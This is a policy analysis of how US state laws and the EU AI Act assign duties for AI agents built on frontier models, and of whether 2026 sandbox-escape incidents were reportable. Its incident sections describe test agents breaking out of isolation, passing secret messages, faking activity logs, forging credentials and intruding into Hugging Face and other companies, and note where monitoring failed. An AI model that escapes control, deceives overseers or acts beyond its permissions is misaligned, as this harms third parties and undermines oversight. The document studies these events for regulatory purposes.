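Suppose the start-up's agent is working overnight, unsupervised, on a payment company's network. It breaks into the systems of several connected banks and destroys records, causing losses of $1.2 billion. Investigators later repeat the events in a test network and find that the harm required both the model and the scaffold. The same model can describe the attack in a chat window but cannot carry it out there, and a weaker model in the same scaffold gets stuck at the first login page.

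The developer could argue that the start-up's software caused the losses, since the model could do nothing without it. This argument would probably fail. The exclusion depends on whether the model materially contributed, and the definition doesn't require the model to be the only cause or even the main one. The model chose the targets and wrote the commands, which is a material contribution in any ordinary sense.

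A better argument for the developer is that its own model made no difference, because several rival models would have done the same in that scaffold. But the exclusion for other software has no test of whether an alternative was available. The legislature knew how to write one, since a separate exclusion covers information that a model outputs if people could get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". Even there, another foundation model doesn't count as a source.

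The developer would have nothing to report if the model had been incidental, for example if an ordinary script had deleted the records and the model had only written a summary of the night's work. The case is harder if the model listed five possible repairs and the start-up's software automatically ran the first, which destroyed the records. The model probably contributed materially, because its advice led directly to the harm, but the act does not define "materially" and no court has ruled on what it means.

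The law firm Davis Polk says New York's act has the same exclusion and gives private parties no right to sue. The banks would have to sue the start-up or the developer under ordinary liability law, and the start-up would have no obligations to the state under the act.

### The one-third rule in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds an agent can in principle become the provider of the model inside it. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the company modifies the model in a way that significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is about 2.7 × 10^24 operations for the open-weight model in the table.

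Scaffolding almost never meets this criterion because it involves no training. A company that also trained the model to use its tools would have to count that training, but 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning would be only about 1% of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The guidelines distinguish modifying a model from integrating it into a system, and their example of modification is fine-tuning. One could still argue that changing the scaffold counts as modification under the test behind the one-third figure, because doing so has moved a single model's benchmark score by more than 30 points, which looks like a significant change in capabilities. The figure is only indicative, and the Commission says its approach may change, so this reading remains possible.

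The Commission justifies the rule on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. By that reasoning, the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes that it can foresee. This is consistent with the Code of Practice, which requires providers to test models with the tools that customers are likely to attach.

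A builder that does not know and cannot estimate the original training compute of a model with systemic risk becomes a provider if its further training uses more than a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the builder knew that the model had taken 5 × 10^26 operations to train, it could use up to 1.7 × 10^26, fifty times as much. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so this difference could matter to a company that trains a leading model further.

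The EU rules also deal better with shared training. If a company adds 3 × 10^24 operations to the open-weight model in the table, it passes the one-third threshold and becomes a provider. The guidelines include the compute used to train the weights a model starts from, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the law presumes that the new model has systemic risk. The second company would have the full set of duties. In the equivalent Californian case, apparently nobody would have any.

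A company that builds an agent can become the model's provider even without modifying the model. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use there, but a start-up builds an agent on it and sells the agent in Europe anyway. Under the guidelines, the start-up counts as the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, the start-up must assess and reduce that risk even though it did not train the model. A small company building agents could fall under this rule much more easily than under the one-third rule.

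### What an agent's builder owes for the system

A company that sells an agent in the EU under its own name is normally the provider of an AI system, wherever it is based. Its duties depend mostly on what the agent is for. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. The maximum fines are the same as for model providers.

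The heavier duties apply to high-risk uses, such as helping a court research the law. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

An agent that repairs login faults is not normally in a high-risk category, so its builder has few duties beyond transparency. Those duties stay the same if the builder lets the agent change live websites all night without approval. The Commission can consider autonomy when it classifies a model, but giving a finished agent more permissions does not make its use high-risk.

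The start-up using the API is entitled to documentation from the model's provider for building the model into a system, and it can complain to the AI Office if the provider doesn't supply it. The company using the open-weight model may get less. Providers of open models without systemic risk don't have to prepare that documentation if they release the model under a free licence, don't charge for it and publish the weights. They must still make basic information public, including the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

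### Two supervisors for similar agents

Who supervises an agent depends on who trained the model inside it. The AI Office has exclusive authority over agents from the model's own developer or its group, except in cases listed in *Article 75* of the amended Act. These include regulated products, law enforcement, courts and some financial institutions. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

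If OpenAI sells Codex in Europe with its own model inside, the AI Office therefore supervises both the model and the agent. If a start-up sells a similar agent built on the same model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the agent. The same system-level duties apply to both agents, but the AI Office can inspect remotely or on site and can have an agent withdrawn from the market after notifying the national authorities concerned.

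National supervision was slow to start. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had named their contact point to the Commission, although the deadline was August 2025. For now, the start-up's agent may attract less attention than the developer's, even if it has broader permissions.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the AI Office's five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years. This could help when investigators need time to establish whether a model or another company's software caused the harm.

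### An attack through the attackers' own framework

In November 2025, Anthropic described an attack of this general kind in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the scaffolding was partly theirs and partly Anthropic's. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

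SB 53 was not yet in force, and the known damage was far below its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. If a similar attack did reach that threshold, the exclusion for other software would do little to protect the model's developer, since on these figures the model carried out most of the attack. The attackers would be liable under criminal law, and the state AI laws would add nothing to their liability.

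In the EU, the group might technically be the provider of a system it put into service for its own use, but regulators don't expect criminals or spies to file the required paperwork, so the duties that matter are the model provider's. The European Commission treats an incident or malfunction of a model as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, which suggests that a model provider cannot ignore harm just because someone else's agent caused it.

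Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the targets. It could do so because the attackers' requests ran through its service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen the requests.

### Should downstream developers have duties of their own?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) studies this choice for the EU and the UK. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's foundation model. It counts scaffolding as a modification, so all three builders in the table qualify.

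The main argument for regulating these companies is that they control what the agent can do. The start-up chooses the tools, decides which commands need a person's approval, and knows which customers have given the agent access to live systems. The model's developer may know none of this. If a regulator has power only over the model's developer, it has to wait for that developer to act. Williams and colleagues add that direct duties would make it clear to well-meaning builders what the law requires of them. Even a simple registration rule would show regulators who is building what.

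Leaving builders out also gives developers a reason to reorganise. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could have a subsidiary make modifications that the law forbids or restricts for the parent. California's SB 53 seems open to a version of this. It counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a frontier developer is large, but only the person that trained the model is a frontier developer. A developer could move its agent products into a subsidiary, which would argue that it is in the same position as the start-up. The state would presumably reply that the subsidiary was acting for its parent.

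The number of builders is a serious objection to regulating them. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Over 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of the year. Most of these builders probably pose no catastrophic risk, and a regulator could not check them all. Compliance costs would also weigh most heavily on small firms, and this might leave the market to the large developers.

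Builders may also know too little about the model to judge its risks. A start-up with only API access cannot inspect the weights or the training data, and research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. This is a good reason not to require every start-up to produce a full safety assessment of the model, but a much weaker reason to exempt tools and permissions. A company doesn't need to know how a model was trained to log its agent's commands, to require approval before the agent changes a bank's records, or to tell the model's developer when something goes badly wrong.

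The alternative is to make the model's developer control what its customers build. It could vet customers, watch for misuse, restrict some modifications and leave a safety margin for others. Williams and colleagues favour duties of this kind, but note that many would be impractical for open models and that developers could respond with excessive restrictions or surveillance. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. Companies already run the technology behind 15 of them commercially, but these methods are ready only if the model's operator cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities. Such controls may stop an ordinary criminal with an API account, but a well-resourced state group could evade them.

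Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the model's developer, and adding duties on downstream developers only if these prove insufficient. In March 2025, they found verifiable examples of harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". Anthropic's report, published eight months later, is weak evidence for regulating start-ups, since the attackers it describes would have ignored any such rules.

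If downstream regulation does become necessary, they suggest limiting it with three questions:

- Does the law already regulate the original model?
- Has the downstream developer knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way?
- If not, does it have other reasons to believe that its modification could create an unacceptable risk?

A builder would be covered if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. It would have to register, then show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken measures to reduce it. For the third question, regulators could look for a warning from the model's developer, a large amount of compute, or much better performance than the original model on tasks used in high-risk fields. A start-up would therefore be covered if its agent was far better at attacking networks than the model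 alone, but not if it sold an agent for booking meetings.

The EU already uses a test based on foreseeable results for one narrow danger. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to any company that sells the system, whether or not it trained the model and regardless of how much compute the training used. Users are liable only if they use the system to make such material. No equivalent rule exists for agents that can break into networks, and one would be harder to write because security companies sell such agents for legitimate testing.

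The first of the three questions limits the proposal's scope. Williams and colleagues want downstream duties to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to models the law doesn't cover. In the US, this would exclude the company building on the open-weight model, even if its scaffold made the agent as dangerous as one built on a frontier model.

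## Did the incident rules cover the autonomous intrusions of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that agents running the developers' own models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Because the developers had trained the models themselves, it was fairly clear who would have to report. But California's emergency office concluded that the largest of these intrusions was not reportable, mainly because SB 53 sets a high threshold for harm.

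### The intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The company had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and given the agents no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The agents could run code in an isolated environment and install software packages through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

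OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for each other in the package service. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

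Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this a day later.

Anthropic then searched its own records and described three cases among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. The model, Claude, was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but misconfigured test environments built by an outside company, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude gained access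 to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model, which a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a weakness in an outside service. By September, Google had confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

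Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### SB 53's four kinds of incident

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not the model is on sale. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. OpenAI therefore could not have used the fact that its research model was unreleased as a reason not to report. If the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, as seems likely, whether the act required a report depends on whether the intrusion fits any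 of its four definitions of a critical safety incident.

**Access to model weights.** The act covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. In its account, OpenAI mentions stolen data and credentials but no stolen weights, and nobody has reported an injury. Even a foreign government's theft of a leading model's weights would not count as this kind of incident if nobody was hurt.

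**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the types of catastrophic risk well, since these include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known losses at Hugging Face were far below those thresholds.

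A lawyer could argue that the risk "materialises" as soon as a model carries out such an attack, so that any resulting harm is enough for a critical safety incident. The more natural reading is that a risk of very large losses materialises when those losses occur. Otherwise, a small theft by an unsupervised agent could qualify.

**Loss of control.** The act does not define loss of control, but the phrase seems to fit agents that leave their test environment and attack another company. The Hugging Face case falls outside this definition only because the loss of control must cause "death or bodily injury". One injury would be enough. If the agents had broken into a hospital and delayed an operation, and the delay had injured a patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report it. If they had destroyed $900 million of business records and hurt nobody, neither this definition nor the one for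 catastrophic harm would apply.

The definition covering **deception of the developer** is the only one that does not require actual harm. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

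There is some evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing an independent investigation by METR, reports that the agents left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's timeline also includes forged administrator credentials. Much of the agents' other activity was exploiting software flaws, which can defeat a control without deceiving anyone. The agents were trying to obtain test answers, but that would not excuse any deception they used to get past OpenAI's controls.

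The exclusion in California's AI law covers only deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI. The agents' unauthorised messages had also begun in May, during a training run rather than an evaluation.

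The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. OpenAI could argue that the agents were focused on a narrow test and never tried to cause mass harm. But the company also called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Deception is therefore a plausible ground for a report, and by far the strongest of the four.

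It would not have helped with Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and its models reached the internet through a connection that was already open.

### California's response

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Neither remark addresses deception. The committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

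Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents could involve a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested.

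Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the criticism ignored his signing of SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

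OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment, but it had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI's proposed definition includes conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

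The existing reporting duty applies to unreleased frontier models, so part of this request would change less than it appears to. The definition may still exclude a model that has not yet used 10^26 operations in training, but that gap is narrow. The monitoring requirement would add more. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

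### Was the gap about models or about harm?

SB 53 regulates trained models and not agents, but that may not explain the gap. The software around the model did matter, though. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's production scaffolding and system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model).

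If California had also counted tools, memory and autonomy when deciding which models to cover, it would have made no difference. OpenAI's models were very likely covered already, and the intrusion would still have caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion in damage.

If California had kept its compute threshold but deleted the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the provision on loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion. The gap in this case therefore came from the level of harm the provision required, not from the law's focus on models.

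Because the act focuses on models, it would not require a report if the same agents ran on a model below the threshold, whatever the harm. Lowering the harm requirement would not change that.

### What other rules would have required

Neither New York's nor Illinois's act was in force in July, but both would probably have led to the same result as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three states' definitions as closely aligned and their definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. New York and Illinois set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it applies only to events that are reportable in the first place.

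The EU AI Act's duties did apply then. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
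- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition does not mention cyberattacks, and a limited loss of data may not be serious harm to property. But the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a separate five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline would have little purpose if such breaches fell outside the definition. If the definition did cover the attack, OpenAI had until 25 July to submit an initial report, five days after it traced the attack to its agents.

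The EU rules have a different weakness here, because OpenAI never put the research model on the market. The clearest basis for a report is that agents of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

The clearest rule is in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress. The House text keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but would count any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. It would also count the theft of model weights even if no one is injured. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July at the latest.

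The bill does not define loss of control either, which makes Anthropic's cases harder to classify. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. An open connection might not qualify if control is lost only when a model gets around restrictions, but all four cases would qualify if control is lost whenever a model does something dangerous that its developer neither intended nor noticed.

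Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a lower harm threshold than California's, at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and would also cover loss of control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion would probably have exempted the Hugging Face breach from reporting, even though the bill's sponsors cited the breach as an example of the danger.

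| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Arguable on deception; the state says no | No |
| New York and Illinois | No | Probably the same as California | Probably not |
| EU Act and code | Yes | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol | Possibly, for released models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
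| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No | Probably not | Probably not |

### Early warning or a flood of reports?

The argument for a lower threshold is that serious incidents can have warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline starting at the June alert would have expired 11 days earlier.

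A report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had not understood how serious the activity was, so they might not have recognised it as a reportable incident. Even if they had reported it, a state office might not have known what to do with the report. A reporting duty could still have helped by requiring someone senior at the company to decide whether the alert qualified. OpenAI has acknowledged that the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board.

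Public disclosure also helped other developers. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents dating back to January. By the time of its first report, Anthropic had contacted two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. A confidential report to California might not have prompted that review, because the act exempts incident reports from the public records law and requires the state to publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year.

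The public also cannot rely on developers to disclose every incident voluntarily. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

A duty to report confirmed break-ins at outside organisations would have produced only a handful of reports from Anthropic. The company's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. Anthropic found no incidents of similar or greater severity beyond the four it already knew about. A low threshold could still bury officials in trivial reports, and a duty to report every suspicious transcript would be useless.

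OpenAI's proposed wording could produce far more reports, because it covers conduct that "could" compromise another party's information. Read literally, that might include a successful attack on an imaginary company in a properly isolated test. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem because it doesn't define "loss of control". During training, OpenAI's agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and it is unclear how much of this the bill would make reportable.

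METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically but investigate only the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise list how to sort incident information among the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

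Officials could probably handle a report for every confirmed break-in at an outside organisation. But a rule limited to break-ins would not have covered the June alert, which came after OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and before they entered Hugging Face, when a warning would have been most useful.

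## What triggers could reach capability added after training?

A trigger is the fact that brings a company or its product under a law. Covering an agent whose model falls below the compute threshold would take a different trigger, because a lower harm threshold would still leave that agent out. Researchers and policy analysts have discussed six alternatives: the compute used to run a model, everything that goes into developing it, the size of the company, measured capability, where the model runs, and what people use it for.

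Suppose a company has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, its largest so far. It sells the model inside an agent with a browser, a memory and a scaffold built for testing network security, and on hard jobs it allows 100 times the usual inference compute. The company spends $400 million a year on AI research and development. A start-up sells a rival agent that uses the same model through the company's API. None of the three state laws covers either company.

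If a new trigger were harder than training compute to calculate in advance or to check from outside, it would have to make up for that disadvantage by covering agents like the start-up's. It should do so without burdening thousands of firms.

### Counting inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the compute threshold but add a credit for heavy inference. A regulator would take the inference compute that an efficiently trained model normally needs, measure how far the developer exceeds it, and convert the excess into training compute. The model would count as crossing the threshold if its original training compute plus the credit exceeded it.

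In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 for inference but uses 10^15. They credit it with two orders of magnitude of training compute, which takes it to 10^26 and well over the European threshold. (They call the rise from 10^11 to 10^15 three orders of magnitude, though it is four. The total still stands on their estimate that savings on most tasks level off at about two.)

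This rule would easily cover the security agent, since at the 0.7 exchange rate it is equivalent to a model trained with 2 × 10^27 operations. But the agent's underlying model is so close to the threshold that 1.4 times the normal inference compute would be enough to cross it, and almost any model that reasons before answering uses more than that. For developers that allow 100 times the normal inference compute, which is worth 25 times the training compute, the rule would in effect lower the threshold to 4 × 10^24 operations.

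The count would include long runs, repeated attempts and teams of copies, since they all use more operations. It would miss a better scaffold or a new tool that needs no extra compute. A less efficient scaffold would also make a model count as more capable. Kimi K3, for example, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one coding scaffold as in another, with no large difference in results.

Ord, who objected that such a count would depend on each customer's use, suggests basing the threshold only on how the developer trained the model. The usual threshold of 10^26 would stay, and a lower one, such as 10^24, would apply to models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A developer would know before release which threshold applied. The security agent's model would be covered if it had been through such training. The lower threshold is a hundredth of the usual one, which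 matches the hundredfold credit that Pistillo and Villalobos allow for most tasks.

Ord concedes that two thresholds would be more complicated and leave fewer bright lines. The distinction between the two groups of models has also faded. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that essentially every other frontier company copied the approach of OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model released in September 2024. If nearly all new models have had this training, only the lower threshold matters.

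That might be acceptable. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models trained with more than 10^24 operations at the end of 2024, and fewer than 20 with models above 10^25. A regulator could handle several times as many if the duties were light. Their own rule would be harder to administer because, in mathematics and coding, where extra inference helps most, a regulator would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 operations, and hundreds of models were already above 10^23.

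They similarly propose a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Maldonado notes that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

### Counting everything that goes into development

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry that developers will move work into whatever the law leaves out. They would count all the technical costs and compute used to develop a model, including abandoned versions, synthetic data and any "teacher" model used for distillation. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model used as V3's teacher.

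Their definition of development expressly includes creating scaffolding and testing AI systems, but this would add very little to the count. The definition excludes human labour, so a scaffold that engineers write by hand adds nothing. It also excludes operations, so customers' use of the agent doesn't count. If the company had its own agents write and test the scaffold, that compute would count. But even 10 billion tokens from a model of this size would take only about 9 × 10^21 computing operations, roughly 0.01% of the original training run.

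The company might be covered anyway. Its model is only 2 × 10^25 operations short of the threshold, and the operations used for abandoned training runs and synthetic data could easily make up the difference. The law would then cover the right company, but for reasons unrelated to its agent.

The start-up would almost certainly stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, but a start-up that rents the model would count only its own spending. A company that downloads an open-weight model would start its count at zero, because their principles exempt resources that others release for free. This is more lenient than California's law, which counts the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for instance within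 six months, and they leave regulators to decide how to treat open models that had already passed the threshold.

Counting so much compute could discourage safety work, since tests for dangerous capabilities also use it. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, provided the developer justifies each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, so that a developer could not avoid the trigger by spending heavily on human-made data while keeping its operation count low.

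Other accounting problems are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a restarted training run should count twice, and what should happen if a covered model discovers a better design that the developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. They accept that a legislature could answer these questions, but doubt that the answers would stay clear as methods change or be the same in different states. Itemised reports would at least make the disagreements visible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended not counting repeated computation and abandoned branches, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

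### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover the large companies that build the most powerful models and systems, instead of trying to decide which models matter, because capabilities and risks increasingly come from scaffolding and from the compute used to run a system. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

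A covered company might report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between those reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of such decisions include integrating an existing model into a new system. This approach covers additions made after training without anyone having to decide when a model becomes a new model. The developer that released a chatbot in March and sold browser-controlling agents in October could not avoid disclosure by arguing that the model had not been "substantially modified". It could still dispute whether the gain in capability was substantial, but that is the more relevant question.

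The financial tests in the US laws apply only after a model has qualified by compute. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations is not a large frontier developer in any of the three states. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a spending test. Under the House text, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, including spending on modification and evaluation. But the company must first have trained a frontier model.

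Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, as a possible intermediate step, designs that combine a model-based trigger with duties for the whole company. The July 2025 version of SB 53 came close to this. Such a design would not reach the security agent, because its developer has no model above the threshold.

A company could try to evade a spending test by splitting its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that a sham split would be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

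The security agent shows a more serious weakness in the sample rule. Its developer spends $400 million a year, so the rule would not apply, though it would apply to a company with a larger budget that sold the same agent. A lower spending limit would cover this developer but probably not the start-up. Even a large agent company might argue that it is exempt if it only writes software for other developers' models, because the sample text covers work intended "to develop or train" models.

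Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for those models. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules, because some risks will appear at those companies first. This is a good argument for company-based rules as one part of a larger system, but such rules offer little protection against an open-weight model that is months behind the leaders and can already complete a simulated network attack.

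### Defining the category by measured capability

A statute could define frontier models directly by capability, which compute is supposed to indicate. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write such a definition in consultation with companies, base it on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm, and update it regularly. She argues that the current compute threshold of 10^26 has no strong technical basis. It came from a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it, and Grok 3 was the first to do so in February 2025. Two models with identical capabilities can now fall under different rules because of the threshold.

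This trigger could in principle cover every kind of addition, because a tool, a scaffold or a larger token budget counts if it raises a test score. But the result depends on how the testers equip the model, which Maldonado does not specify. The security agent might score well below the threshold when tested as a plain chatbot but be covered when tested with its own scaffold. The start-up's agent would be covered only if the definition applied to whole systems.

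Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. They also point out that nobody agrees yet on how to measure many of these capabilities, especially while a model is still in training, and that one purpose of early regulation is to find out how.

A law could address most of this in two steps. A fairly low compute threshold would determine which developers must run the tests, using tools and token budgets that the regulator sets, and the results would determine which developers have the heavier duties. Developers could not then avoid the law by not testing. Heim and Koessler similarly advise using compute only as a first filter, and the EU already combines a presumption based on compute with the power to designate models on wider grounds, including their tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves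 accept in a note that a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators wrote it cautiously.

A developer would still not know for certain whether it was covered until the tests finished, after it had paid for the training run.

### Placing duties where the model runs

The company in the example runs its model on servers that it owns or rents, and every request from the start-up's agent passes through them. A law could place duties on whoever operates those servers. Of the twenty mechanisms that Ansari examined, six monitor what a model does, seven verify the records, and seven stop or restrict the model.

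| Ansari's rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens for each request; identifying customers; rules on which actions an agent may take; an off-switch |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware that a particular model produced an answer |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a stated computation produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring energy use and cost for each request |

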